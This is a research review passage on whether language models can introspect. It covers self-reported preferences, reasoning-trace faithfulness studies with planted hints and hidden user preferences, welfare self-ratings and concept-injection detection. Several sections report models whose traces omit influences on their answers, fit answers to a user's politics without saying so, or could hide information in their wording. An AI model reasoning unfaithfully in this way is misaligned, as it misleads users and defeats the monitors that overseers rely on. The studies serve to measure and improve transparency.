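The team checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that the accurate reporters, at least, did not learn the two tasks separately. It fits the idea that the model stores a character's tastes once and uses them for both tasks, which would not require it to monitor its choices as it makes them.

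Every accurate reporter was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint, so the difference in similarity could reflect something else that changed between the two checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues also looked within the earlier checkpoint, which reported some of its 100 characters far more accurately than others. Similarity correlated with accuracy there too, but only at 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

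The two groups' scores also overlap, with some accurate reporters having low similarity, so the method cannot yet show whether an individual model is reporting accurately. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights through a process unrelated to its choices.

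## Thinking aloud and the reasoning traces of language models

Morris's participants reported their weights after making 100 choices, and Plunkett's models reported theirs in separate conversations. Reports can also be made during the task. Psychologists often ask people to say what they are thinking while they solve a problem, and many current language models write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces for itself before it answers.

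### What people can say while they think

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a theory of when verbal reports are reliable. People can put into words whatever they are attending to at the moment. This information is in short-term memory (now usually called working memory), which holds perhaps four familiar items. People cannot report a process that leaves nothing there.

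Most adults remember that 3 + 4 is 7, so they have no steps to describe. A person multiplying 17 by 45 in her head has to keep track of intermediate results, such as 7 × 45 = 315, and can say each one as it comes up. With practice, people stop attending to such steps, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.

Reports made during a task are more reliable than later ones because working memory loses its contents within seconds once attention moves on. Afterwards, a person has to search long-term memory, and she may recall a different occasion or fill a gap by guessing. The wording of the question also matters. She can answer yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything, so it is stronger evidence if she mentions unprompted that she was trying to get X first. Asking for reasons is even less reliable, since people often act without thinking about their reasons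 and then have to infer them.

Ericsson and Simon used this theory to answer Nisbett and Wilson, pointing out that many of the pair's experiments asked for information that nobody had attended to. For example, a student cannot remember why she reacted differently from students in another group, because she never made that comparison. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out a neglected detail of Maier's experiment with the two cords. The only people who failed to mention his hint were those who said that the solution had come to them in a single step rather than several.

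Ericsson and Simon disagree with Nisbett and Wilson less than it seems, because the information Ericsson and Simon place in short-term memory is much the same as what Nisbett and Wilson already accepted that people know. Neither theory predicts that shoppers would report how a stocking's position affected their choice.

### Whether speaking changes the thinking

Thinking aloud during a task is of little use as a report if it changes how people do the task. Karpf tested whether it does in 1973 by showing people slides of letter pairs and asking them to work out which feature, such as size or colour, picked out the right letter. The 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. Ericsson and Simon expected this delay because the speakers had to translate what they saw into words.

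Explaining each step is different from thinking aloud, and it can improve performance. In 1962 Gagné and Smith tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. People who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey later found the same benefit when people stated their reasons silently, so the improvement came from looking for reasons, not from speaking.

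Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03). Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and every kind of reporting tended to slow people down.

An average near zero can hide small effects on particular tasks. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think‐Alouds and Eye Tracking*, pointed out that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. They added equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. In their study, advanced learners of English read short texts containing made-up words. Those who thought aloud understood the texts as well as silent readers did, but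 were slightly better at recognising the made-up words later, an effect that memory researchers would have to allow for.

Thinking aloud can also show whether a test measures what it should. *Tell Us What You Really Think* examined trick questions meant to measure reflection, each with a tempting wrong answer. People who thought aloud scored about the same as a control group. Most of their correct answers involved reflection and most of their tempting wrong ones did not, but both kinds of answer had exceptions that the scores alone could not have shown.

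### A report that later steps depend on

A person who thinks aloud could usually have solved the problem silently. A language model's reasoning trace, however, is both a report and part of the computation, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether the model uses the trace, whether the trace is complete, and whether it accurately describes the process that led to the answer.

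Suppose that a model's trace for 17 × 45 is "7 × 45 = 315, 10 × 45 = 450, total 765". A researcher can test whether the model uses the trace by changing 315 to 325, deleting the total and letting the model continue. If it answers 775, it used the written number, and if it answers 765, it either corrected the mistake or got the answer some other way. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models in 2023, cutting traces short, rewording them and inserting mistakes. The answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

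A trace can matter to the answer without describing how the model reached it. In 2024 Pfau and colleagues trained transformers to solve problems with a row of dots in place of written reasoning. The extra positions allowed more computation, but the dots did not describe it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that ordinary sentences could serve the same purpose. They also discuss traces that justify an answer the model had already chosen, and traces that carry hidden information in their exact wording. No single test detects all of these. Changing a trace's content shows whether the answer depends on that content, and rewording the trace shows whether the particular words matter.

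Testing whether a trace accurately describes the model's process usually requires evidence from inside the model, like the evidence that cast doubt on Haiku's account of carrying the one. Testing whether a trace is complete is easier, because a researcher can introduce an influence and check whether the trace mentions it.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a suggested answer could change a model's choice without appearing in its written explanation. The models they tested had not been trained to reason at length. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans reported that cues that had influenced a model's answer appeared significantly more often in the explanations of reasoning models than in those of other models. Still, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that the hints a model had used appeared in its reasoning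 only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended their experiment to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. Young picks one of the wrong options at random and asks again with a hint that favours it. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Others say that the model chose C in an earlier conversation, or that C comes from unauthorised access to the answer key.
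3. If the model changes its answer to C, Young counts the hint as used.
4. For those cases only, another model judges whether the trace acknowledges that the answer depends on the hint.

Written hints changed the answer in this way 10,276 times, and 69.7% of the traces in these cases contained an acknowledgment of the hint. The last column of the table gives the results of a second method, which counted any traces containing certain key phrases as acknowledgments and passed the rest to a panel of three models.

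| Model | Chen and colleagues | Young, single judge | Young, key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 75% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 40% | 37% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39%, 75% or 95% of the time, depending on the study and the judge. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, Young used a broader criterion for acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. A single percentage therefore describes a model poorly. The two methods of judging disagreed most about hints attributed to a professor, where key phrases gave a rate of 97.3% and the single judge gave 53.9%. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but by the judge's assessment only about half presented the answer as depending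 on what the professor had said.

Acknowledgement was most common for the stolen answer key (79.4%) and least common for the model's supposed earlier answer (35.5%). Part of this difference may come from how the experiment identifies hint use. When a model is unsure, any added sentence can change its answer, sometimes to the hinted option by chance. Most of these changes would count as unacknowledged use. The earlier-answer hint changed 650 answers, compared with 3,232 for the stolen key. If 200 changes in each group were accidental, they would make up 31% of the changes for the earlier-answer hint and 6% for the stolen key. Researchers can estimate how many changes were accidental from how often answers move to wrong options that the hint did not name.

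Young also searched the traces and final answers for key phrases, and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. He suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. Answers may simply leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will rarely learn about the hint.

### Preferences in emails and notes

An assistant that reads a user's emails may learn what the user would like to hear without anyone suggesting an answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models …*, tested this on 15 open models. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has information about the user's politics. The team put this information in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a summary or raw material such as emails.

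They then measured how often the trace recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. If half of all answers follow the preference and 60% of those have such a trace, the share that follow it with no record is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2

In every model, traces recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the omissions, because the 11 models tested separately identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time.

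The evidence that the preference caused the answers is weaker. The team included a case only if the same model had not taken a side without the cue. But each preference had just two sides, and answers matched the cue only 43% to 58% of the time in each condition. Some may have matched by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to follow the cue for the trace to record.

Results for the newest closed models are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggested that traces from GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, were less faithful in some scenarios than those of an earlier model. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these results.

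An incomplete trace can still be informative. Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), asked other models to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations, and found that every model's explanations improved the predictions. The best explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictors' mistakes, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to 80%. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. The psychologist Karl Duncker, whom Ericsson and Simon quote, similarly held that a record of a person thinking aloud is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

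### Problems too hard to solve silently

One reply to the hint experiments is that they use influences a model can act on without writing anything. A model can follow the hint "The answer is C" without calculating, just as an adult can add 3 and 4 without any intermediate steps to report. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of successive steps before it produces a token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

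Emmons and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by repeating earlier experiments, but making the unwanted behaviour hard enough that the model needed its trace to carry it out. The traces then exposed the behaviour. Pfau's dots are consistent with the argument. They let a network do more computation in parallel, but a dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it cannot carry a result back to the first layer.

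How hard a problem must be before a model needs a written trace depends on the model. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any trace. News reports suggested that the model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, which would allow more steps per token, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. More capable models may come to resemble Ericsson and Simon's experts, who have fewer steps to report. These models can also take some intermediate steps without writing them down.

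Even when a model has to write out the steps of a problem, the trace can leave out an influence that requires no steps. A model might need a long calculation to compare two job applicants and still favour one because of a remark in the prompt that the trace doesn't mention. The argument is therefore much more convincing for plans and calculations than for biases.

### Asking a model how happy it is

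Researchers also ask models to rate their own states numerically, including in model welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and 100 ten-turn conversations for each. After each response, they asked the model a question such as how happy it was right now, from 0 to 9. They removed the question and answer before continuing, so that earlier ratings could not affect later ones.

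The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. A model that gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2 has a rating of 6.7.

To make the happiness probe, the team told a model to act happy or sad and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. Adding this direction to the activations made responses seem happier to an independent judge, and the other probes passed the same test. The team then read each probe during the response that preceded the rating question, and again just before the model answered the question.

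For three of the four states, the ratings rose over the conversation while the probe readings fell. Where ratings and readings were positively and significantly related, the reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for the reading after it.

The question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with readings at the same point after the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last response shifted them just as much, so the shift did not depend on asking about feelings. The reading after the question also comes from the computation that is about to produce the rating, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that it may partly represent the rating itself.

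Steering gives better evidence that the models use these directions. When the team pushed the activations along the direction for a state, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average change ranged from 0.9 to 2.1 points across states. In the two small models where the team also tried 20 random directions, four of the eight effects were larger than the effect of any random direction.

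But a rating that depends on an internal state may still describe the wrong state. The rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. The model's ratings of its own state were also closely related to its ratings of how the user felt. Ratings from larger models matched their own probes no better, but none of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, and none could reason before answering.

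Questionnaires given to people have some of the same problems. Norbert Schwarz described in 1999 how answers depend on a question's wording and context. Asking about a feeling can also change it. Kassam and Mendes found in 2013 that people's bodily reactions to emotional situations depended on whether someone asked about their emotions. Lieberman and colleagues had earlier found that putting feelings into words reduced the response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. Researchers can measure such effects by including a group that goes through the same situation but isn't asked the question.

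In a transformer, unlike in a person, a new question cannot alter the activations at earlier positions in the text, so the state during the previous response remains available through attention. The model could use that state when choosing a number, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does.

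## Can a language model detect a change to its own activations?

Nobody knows the right answer when a model rates its own happiness. Asking it to say more does not help, because it has learned from human writing how people talk about their feelings.

With concept injection, researchers know the right answer because they chose what to add to the activations. The input text is the same with or without an injection, so a classifier that receives only that text, like those Singh and colleagues used in other tests, could do no better than chance. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published the best-known concept injection experiments in October 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

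### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of an internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate but not grounded, because it learned that answer in training and does not inspect its own architecture.
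- Internality: the state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. After writing three sentences about the sea, a model could conclude that it is preoccupied with the sea, but so could any reader.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as a state of its own before or while describing it. This is what Singh and colleagues call a second-order representation.

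To see why the fourth criterion is needed, suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model will probably begin its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" likely to come next. The answer is correct and has an internal cause, but the model may not have represented anything about its own state.

Lindsey therefore asks whether the model detects an injected thought at all. Making the model more likely to say "bread" does not by itself make it say "yes", so some further step has to turn a fact about the model's state into an answer. He treats a correct "yes" as indirect evidence that the model meets the fourth criterion, and acknowledges that his experiments do not demonstrate this directly.

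### Asking about an injected thought

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Lindsey records the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for the same request about other words. The difference, v, is the vector for bread.
2. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, he replaces the residual stream h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
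4. Another model grades the answer. A successful answer is coherent, claims a detection, names the concept, and claims the detection before mentioning the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine production models he tested, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In Opus 4.1, that layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The production models never claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials without one. That result is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

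A model that claims a detection before writing anything about bread cannot have inferred the injection from its own text. When the injection was in a later layer, the model sometimes did infer it that way. Opus 4.1 once denied detecting anything, mentioned its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. In another failed trial it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

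Even a successful answer may be partly confabulated. Opus 4.1 often added details that the experiment could not check, such as that an injected thought felt "overly intense". Among the injected vectors, those for abstract nouns such as "justice" worked best. The model reported random vectors only when they were about four times as strong as the usual concept vectors, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials.

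### Putting words in a model's mouth

Lindsey tested whether an injection acts like an extra word in the text. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models did both tasks for the same sentence well above chance, so the injected concept had not replaced the text.

He used a similar set-up for an experiment that resembles choice blindness. The model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in the answer with a random word such as "bread". He then asks the model whether it meant to say that or if it was an accident. Models usually call it an accident, whereas most people in the original choice-blindness experiment accepted the swapped photograph.

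Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the sentence, before the filled-in answer. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended significantly more often and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the vector for an unrelated word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the answer. The judgement must therefore depend on activations from before the word appeared.

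Lindsey suggests that the model checks the word against a stored intention. It might instead make a new estimate of how well "bread" fits the sentence, using activations that now include the concept of bread. Both processes would use internal information, but only the first would check what the model had been about to say. Lindsey accepts that the actual process could fall anywhere between the two. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network, and the layer that worked best in the main experiment had no effect here, so he concludes that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

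### A shift towards "yes"

An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it did not say "yes" more often. The vector might also make the model more likely to write about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming a detection would be the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, he used another version of the prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

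Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one, in 30 and 50 trials respectively. With an injection, Qwen claimed to detect one in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 4% to 32%, depending on the layer. Plain questions again showed little bias. For example, Qwen said in only 1.5% of trials that it gets tired.

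The bias was larger for questions that resembled the original prompt more closely. Lederman and Mahowald kept the statement that the researcher would do something on half of the trials, but changed what the researcher would do. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it could feel its hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often, in roughly 30% to 60% of trials at comparable settings. A bias specific to this kind of prompt could therefore explain much of the detection rate, though not all of it.

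They withdrew one conclusion after running another control. They had asked Qwen whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. For many layers, it said yes about as often as it did about itself, but for some early layers, much less often. In the first version of the paper, they took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states. But the prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote similarly long prompts about Qwen itself, it said yes just as rarely. A short prompt about another model still left a gap in some layers, but they no longer had much confidence in their original interpretation.

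Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested a more precise version of the objection on Gemma 3 27B. Suppose that a vector v triggers a "yes" only because it has a large enough component along a single direction d:

d · v > θ

The threshold θ cannot be negative, because the model answers "no" when v is zero. It follows that if A and B are the vectors for two concepts, injecting A − B and injecting B − A cannot both trigger a "yes". If they did, then d · (A − B) > θ and d · (B − A) > θ, and adding these gives 0 > 2θ, which is impossible.

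Both differences triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model detected relatively well, and in 3.2% of pairs that it detected poorly. A single direction therefore cannot fully explain detection, although one direction mattered a great deal. When the team replaced the component of well-detected concepts along that direction with that of poorly detected ones, the average detection rate for the well-detected concepts fell from 66% to 39%.

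This result does not rule out every kind of bias, because an injection could work in both directions merely by disrupting the model's usual "no". The plain questions are better evidence against that explanation, because the model still answered them with its usual "no".

### Detecting a change without naming it

Lindsey counted an answer as successful only if the model both claimed to detect an injected concept and named it. This leaves open whether the detection and the naming come from the same process. Lederman and Mahowald argue that they do not. They argue that the model detects that something is unusual without access to what it is, and that when it then names the right concept, it does so because the injection is still pushing it towards related words.

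Qwen gave 4,733 answers that reported a detection but named the wrong concept, and 74.8% of these named "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Partial access to the concept would probably produce more near misses, such as "lake" for "ocean".

The grading weakens this argument. Lederman and Mahowald told the grader to accept anything in the same "semantic neighborhood" as correct, so it would have counted "lake" as a success. Near misses could hardly appear among the wrong answers. It is still striking that most of the remaining answers were the same fruit, and three further experiments support the separation:

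- The original prompt contains a short reply from the model, "Ok." When Lederman and Mahowald replaced it with the concept word, such as "Bread.", Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Without an injection, it still never claimed a detection.
- When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, it claimed detections about as often as before. For injections in the later half of the layers tested, it mentioned the right concept much less often.
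- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words for the earliest layer tested and about 43 for the latest.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information about which concept had been injected remains in the network after the injection stops. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information may not be available to whatever process produces the report.

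A model that detects a change without being able to name it would still be introspecting, since its report depends on the internal change. But this introspection would be much more limited than an answer such as "I detect an injected thought about bread" suggests. Lederman and Mahowald compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which the confident explanation comes afterwards, from a source other than introspection.

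### Injected concepts and instructions in the prompt

In Lindsey's design, the model's activations are unusual on exactly the trials in which he has changed them. Singh and colleagues point out that a correct "yes" could therefore mean that the model detected the change to its activations, or only that it detected something odd. To distinguish these cases, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt emphasized a concept, with lines like "You are obsessed with olives." The model had to say whether the researcher had injected a thought, manipulated the prompt or done nothing.

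The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's answers with one of the two wordings they tried. A few invalid answers are left out.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When a thought was injected, Llama usually reported some kind of manipulation, but it was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to an injected thought. The other open models also failed to reliably distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated prompts. When Gemma 3 27B could report only an injection or nothing, it reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

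Their logical point is correct whatever the models do, because Lindsey's two conditions cannot distinguish the two meanings of "yes". The experimental result reveals less about introspection than it seems to, because the task Llama failed doesn't require any. A reader could identify the manipulated prompts from the instructions in the text, but Llama did so only 27.7% of the time and answered "nothing" in more than half of those trials.

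The layer may matter too. In the main version of the experiment, Llama was best at detecting injections in layer 2 of about 80. A change that early is similar to a change to an input word, so later layers may have had little information for distinguishing the two. Lindsey's best results came from injections two-thirds of the way through Claude. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models he used, because researchers outside Anthropic have no access to the activations.

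### A default "no"

Evidence from inside the models helps explain why most injections go unreported. Lederman and Mahowald converted the residual stream at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. Even when the model went on to deny an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell in the last layers. Injections did not raise the ratio in this way when they asked the model ordinary questions with the answer "no".

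Macar and colleagues traced the process in Gemma with transcoders, the kind of tool that researchers used to study Haiku's addition. They found a set of "gate" features that promote the answer "No" by default. Other features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond more strongly to larger changes and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different features of this second kind, but these suppress a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting and naming.

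The default "no" appears to come from post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed a detection in 42% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers didn't help tell whether there had been an injection. After post-training, it never falsely claimed a detection, but it detected only 10.8% of injections at one injection strength.

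The team could test another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at each stage of training. The ability first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it. The subject of the pairs made little difference, so the model did not need examples about its own states.

Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this kept models from reporting some of the changes they detected. When they ablated the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added to the activations, raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts outside its training set, without increasing false positives.

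The trained vector is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about which trials contain an injection. The network must already have contained most of that information. This makes the result more informative than results from retraining a whole model to detect injections, because retraining may create a new mechanism rather than reveal an existing one. Singh and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa reached 95.5% detection with such retraining.

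### Finding the changed position

Asking a model where a change occurred leaves less room for bias than asking whether one occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that lists ten labelled words. The researchers add a concept vector at one of the words or at none, and the model must answer with a label or "none". They read the answer from the first token alone, so the model cannot draw on text it has already written, and nobody has to grade a description.

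The labels were digits, letters and number words, each in normal and shuffled order. The table gives averages over these six versions and the worst result on clean trials, which had no injection.

| Model | Named the right position | Said "none" on clean trials | Worst version, clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9% | 87.8% | 50.0% |

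Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. A general shift towards "yes" cannot produce these results, because it would not favour the right label. With shuffled digits, Llama named the right position in 36% of injected trials, but it correctly answered "none" for only 4 of 30 clean prompts. Its answers therefore gave some information about where a change was, but they were almost worthless as evidence that there was a change.

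The conditions were also favourable. Zou and colleagues screened the models' English vocabularies and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the percentages do not apply to a typical concept. They added vectors three to six times as long as the original activations, in the first or fourth layer, which again is close to changing the input. As a check, they replaced one of the ten words in the text without injecting anything, and the models named that position only 1% to 11% of the time. But the ten words were already an arbitrary list, so another arbitrary word would hardly stand out.

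A second control replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. The models named the right position in 0% to 7% of trials and reported a change no more often than on clean trials. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large change. This is reasonable if "generic" means responding to every direction, but a detector that responds to only some anomalies would give the same result. Zou and colleagues had also selected concepts that were easy to locate and chosen the layer and strength to suit concept vectors. They made no such choices for the random vectors.

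### Gate heads and router heads

To find out which parts of the network produce the answer, Zou and colleagues used activation patching on attention heads. They looked for sets of 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all the heads in each model, that affect whether the model reports a position. When they copied these "gate heads" from an injected run into a clean one, the model reported positions more often. Copying them from a clean run into an injected one made it say "none" more often. (Macar's gates are features that promote "no", whereas these are attention heads that can affect the answer in either direction.)

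One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. In an injected run, they attend to the token just after the changed one. When the team redirected the heads' attention to another candidate, the model's most common answer became that candidate's label, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

The most informative test combined two injections. Starting from a clean run, the team copied in the gate heads from a run with an injection at, for example, position 2 and the router heads from a run with an injection at position 7. The models answered 7 in 38% to 40% of such trials and 2 in 3% to 5%. In an injected run, clean gate heads kept the rate of "none" high even when the router heads carried information about the position. So partly separate components determine whether the model reports a change and where it reports it.

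### Anomaly detection or introspection

The two sides disagree more about what to call the models' behavior than about what the models do. Zou and colleagues consider anomaly detection compatible with introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the change causes the report without passing through written text and the report is not a direct translation of the change. By that standard, several models can introspect on injected concepts, though unreliably.

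Singh and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires a second-order representation. They argue that accuracy alone can never establish one, so even a perfect score on their own three-way test would not meet the standard. For example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a limit could be very accurate, and its reports would depend directly on an internal state, but it would contain nothing more than a threshold.

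Zou and colleagues offer the gate heads as indirect evidence of something more than a threshold. The gate heads affect whether the model reports the position, so information about the position does not go straight into the answer. But any question with a "none" option, such as which of ten words is the name of a city, seems to require the model to settle both whether there is a match and where it is. Researchers could test whether the same gate heads control the answer to the city question. If they do, these heads are part of the machinery for answering such questions and have no special connection with the model's own states.

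Models never encounter concept injection in training, so whatever detects it must have developed for another purpose. Lindsey guesses that the simplest explanation is several narrow circuits, some of which may use mechanisms unrelated to introspection.

Because of the weaker kind of introspection, researchers who steer a model's activations to study or control its behaviour cannot assume that the model has no information about the steering. For the stronger kind, Singh and colleagues suggest looking for an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as expressing doubt about an answer. The evidence for a signal that responds this broadly is mixed. Macar's common gates respond to many different concepts, but models mostly do not report random directions.

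The signal should also track the intervention, not just a side effect. If it seems to respond to large activations, researchers could find ordinary text that produces equally large ones, and also inject concepts without changing the activations' size. A signal that represents interventions should be active only when a concept is injected.

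## What a language model can put into words and what it cannot

Concept injection tests whether a model can report a state that researchers created. Most of a model's internal states arise from ordinary processing, and no report could cover them all. People cannot report most of their own internal states either. For example, a cook can say which ingredients she plans to buy, but not how her eyes separate a tomato from the leaves around it.

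In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses a neuroscience theory of this difference. They looked for activations that a model can express in words, then tested what else those activations do.

### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement. They work in parallel and mostly in isolation, and what happens inside them is unconscious. Information becomes conscious when it enters a global workspace, which makes it available to all the processors at once. Someone who notices a pan boiling over can say so, reach for the handle and decide to use a bigger pan next time, because speech, movement and planning all receive the same information. The workspace holds little information at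 a time, so different pieces compete to enter it.

Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version of global workspace theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence for it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. About 250 milliseconds after a person consciously sees something, activity suddenly intensifies and spreads across the brain, which they call ignition. A stimulus too weak to notice produces only a brief response in specialised circuits.

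Researchers using global workspace theory measure consciousness mainly by what people report. Because the workspace broadcasts its contents to the processors for speech, people can usually say what is in it, and experimenters count a picture as consciously seen if the participant can say what it was. The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1995 that this measures only access, the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech. People might also have experiences that they forget before they can report them. Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness is nothing more than access. Gurnee and colleagues study only access and take no position on whether models experience anything.

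### The Jacobian lens

Instead of asking the model about itself, Gurnee and colleagues measured which words an activation makes it more likely to say, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

1. Take a text, a layer and a token position t. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream there would change each number in the final layer, at that position and at every later position t′. A table of such derivatives is called a Jacobian.
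2. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 varied texts, to get one table J for each layer:

   J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

3. To read an activation h from that layer, multiply it by J. Then do what the model does after its last layer, which is to rescale the vector and convert it into a score for every token:

   readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

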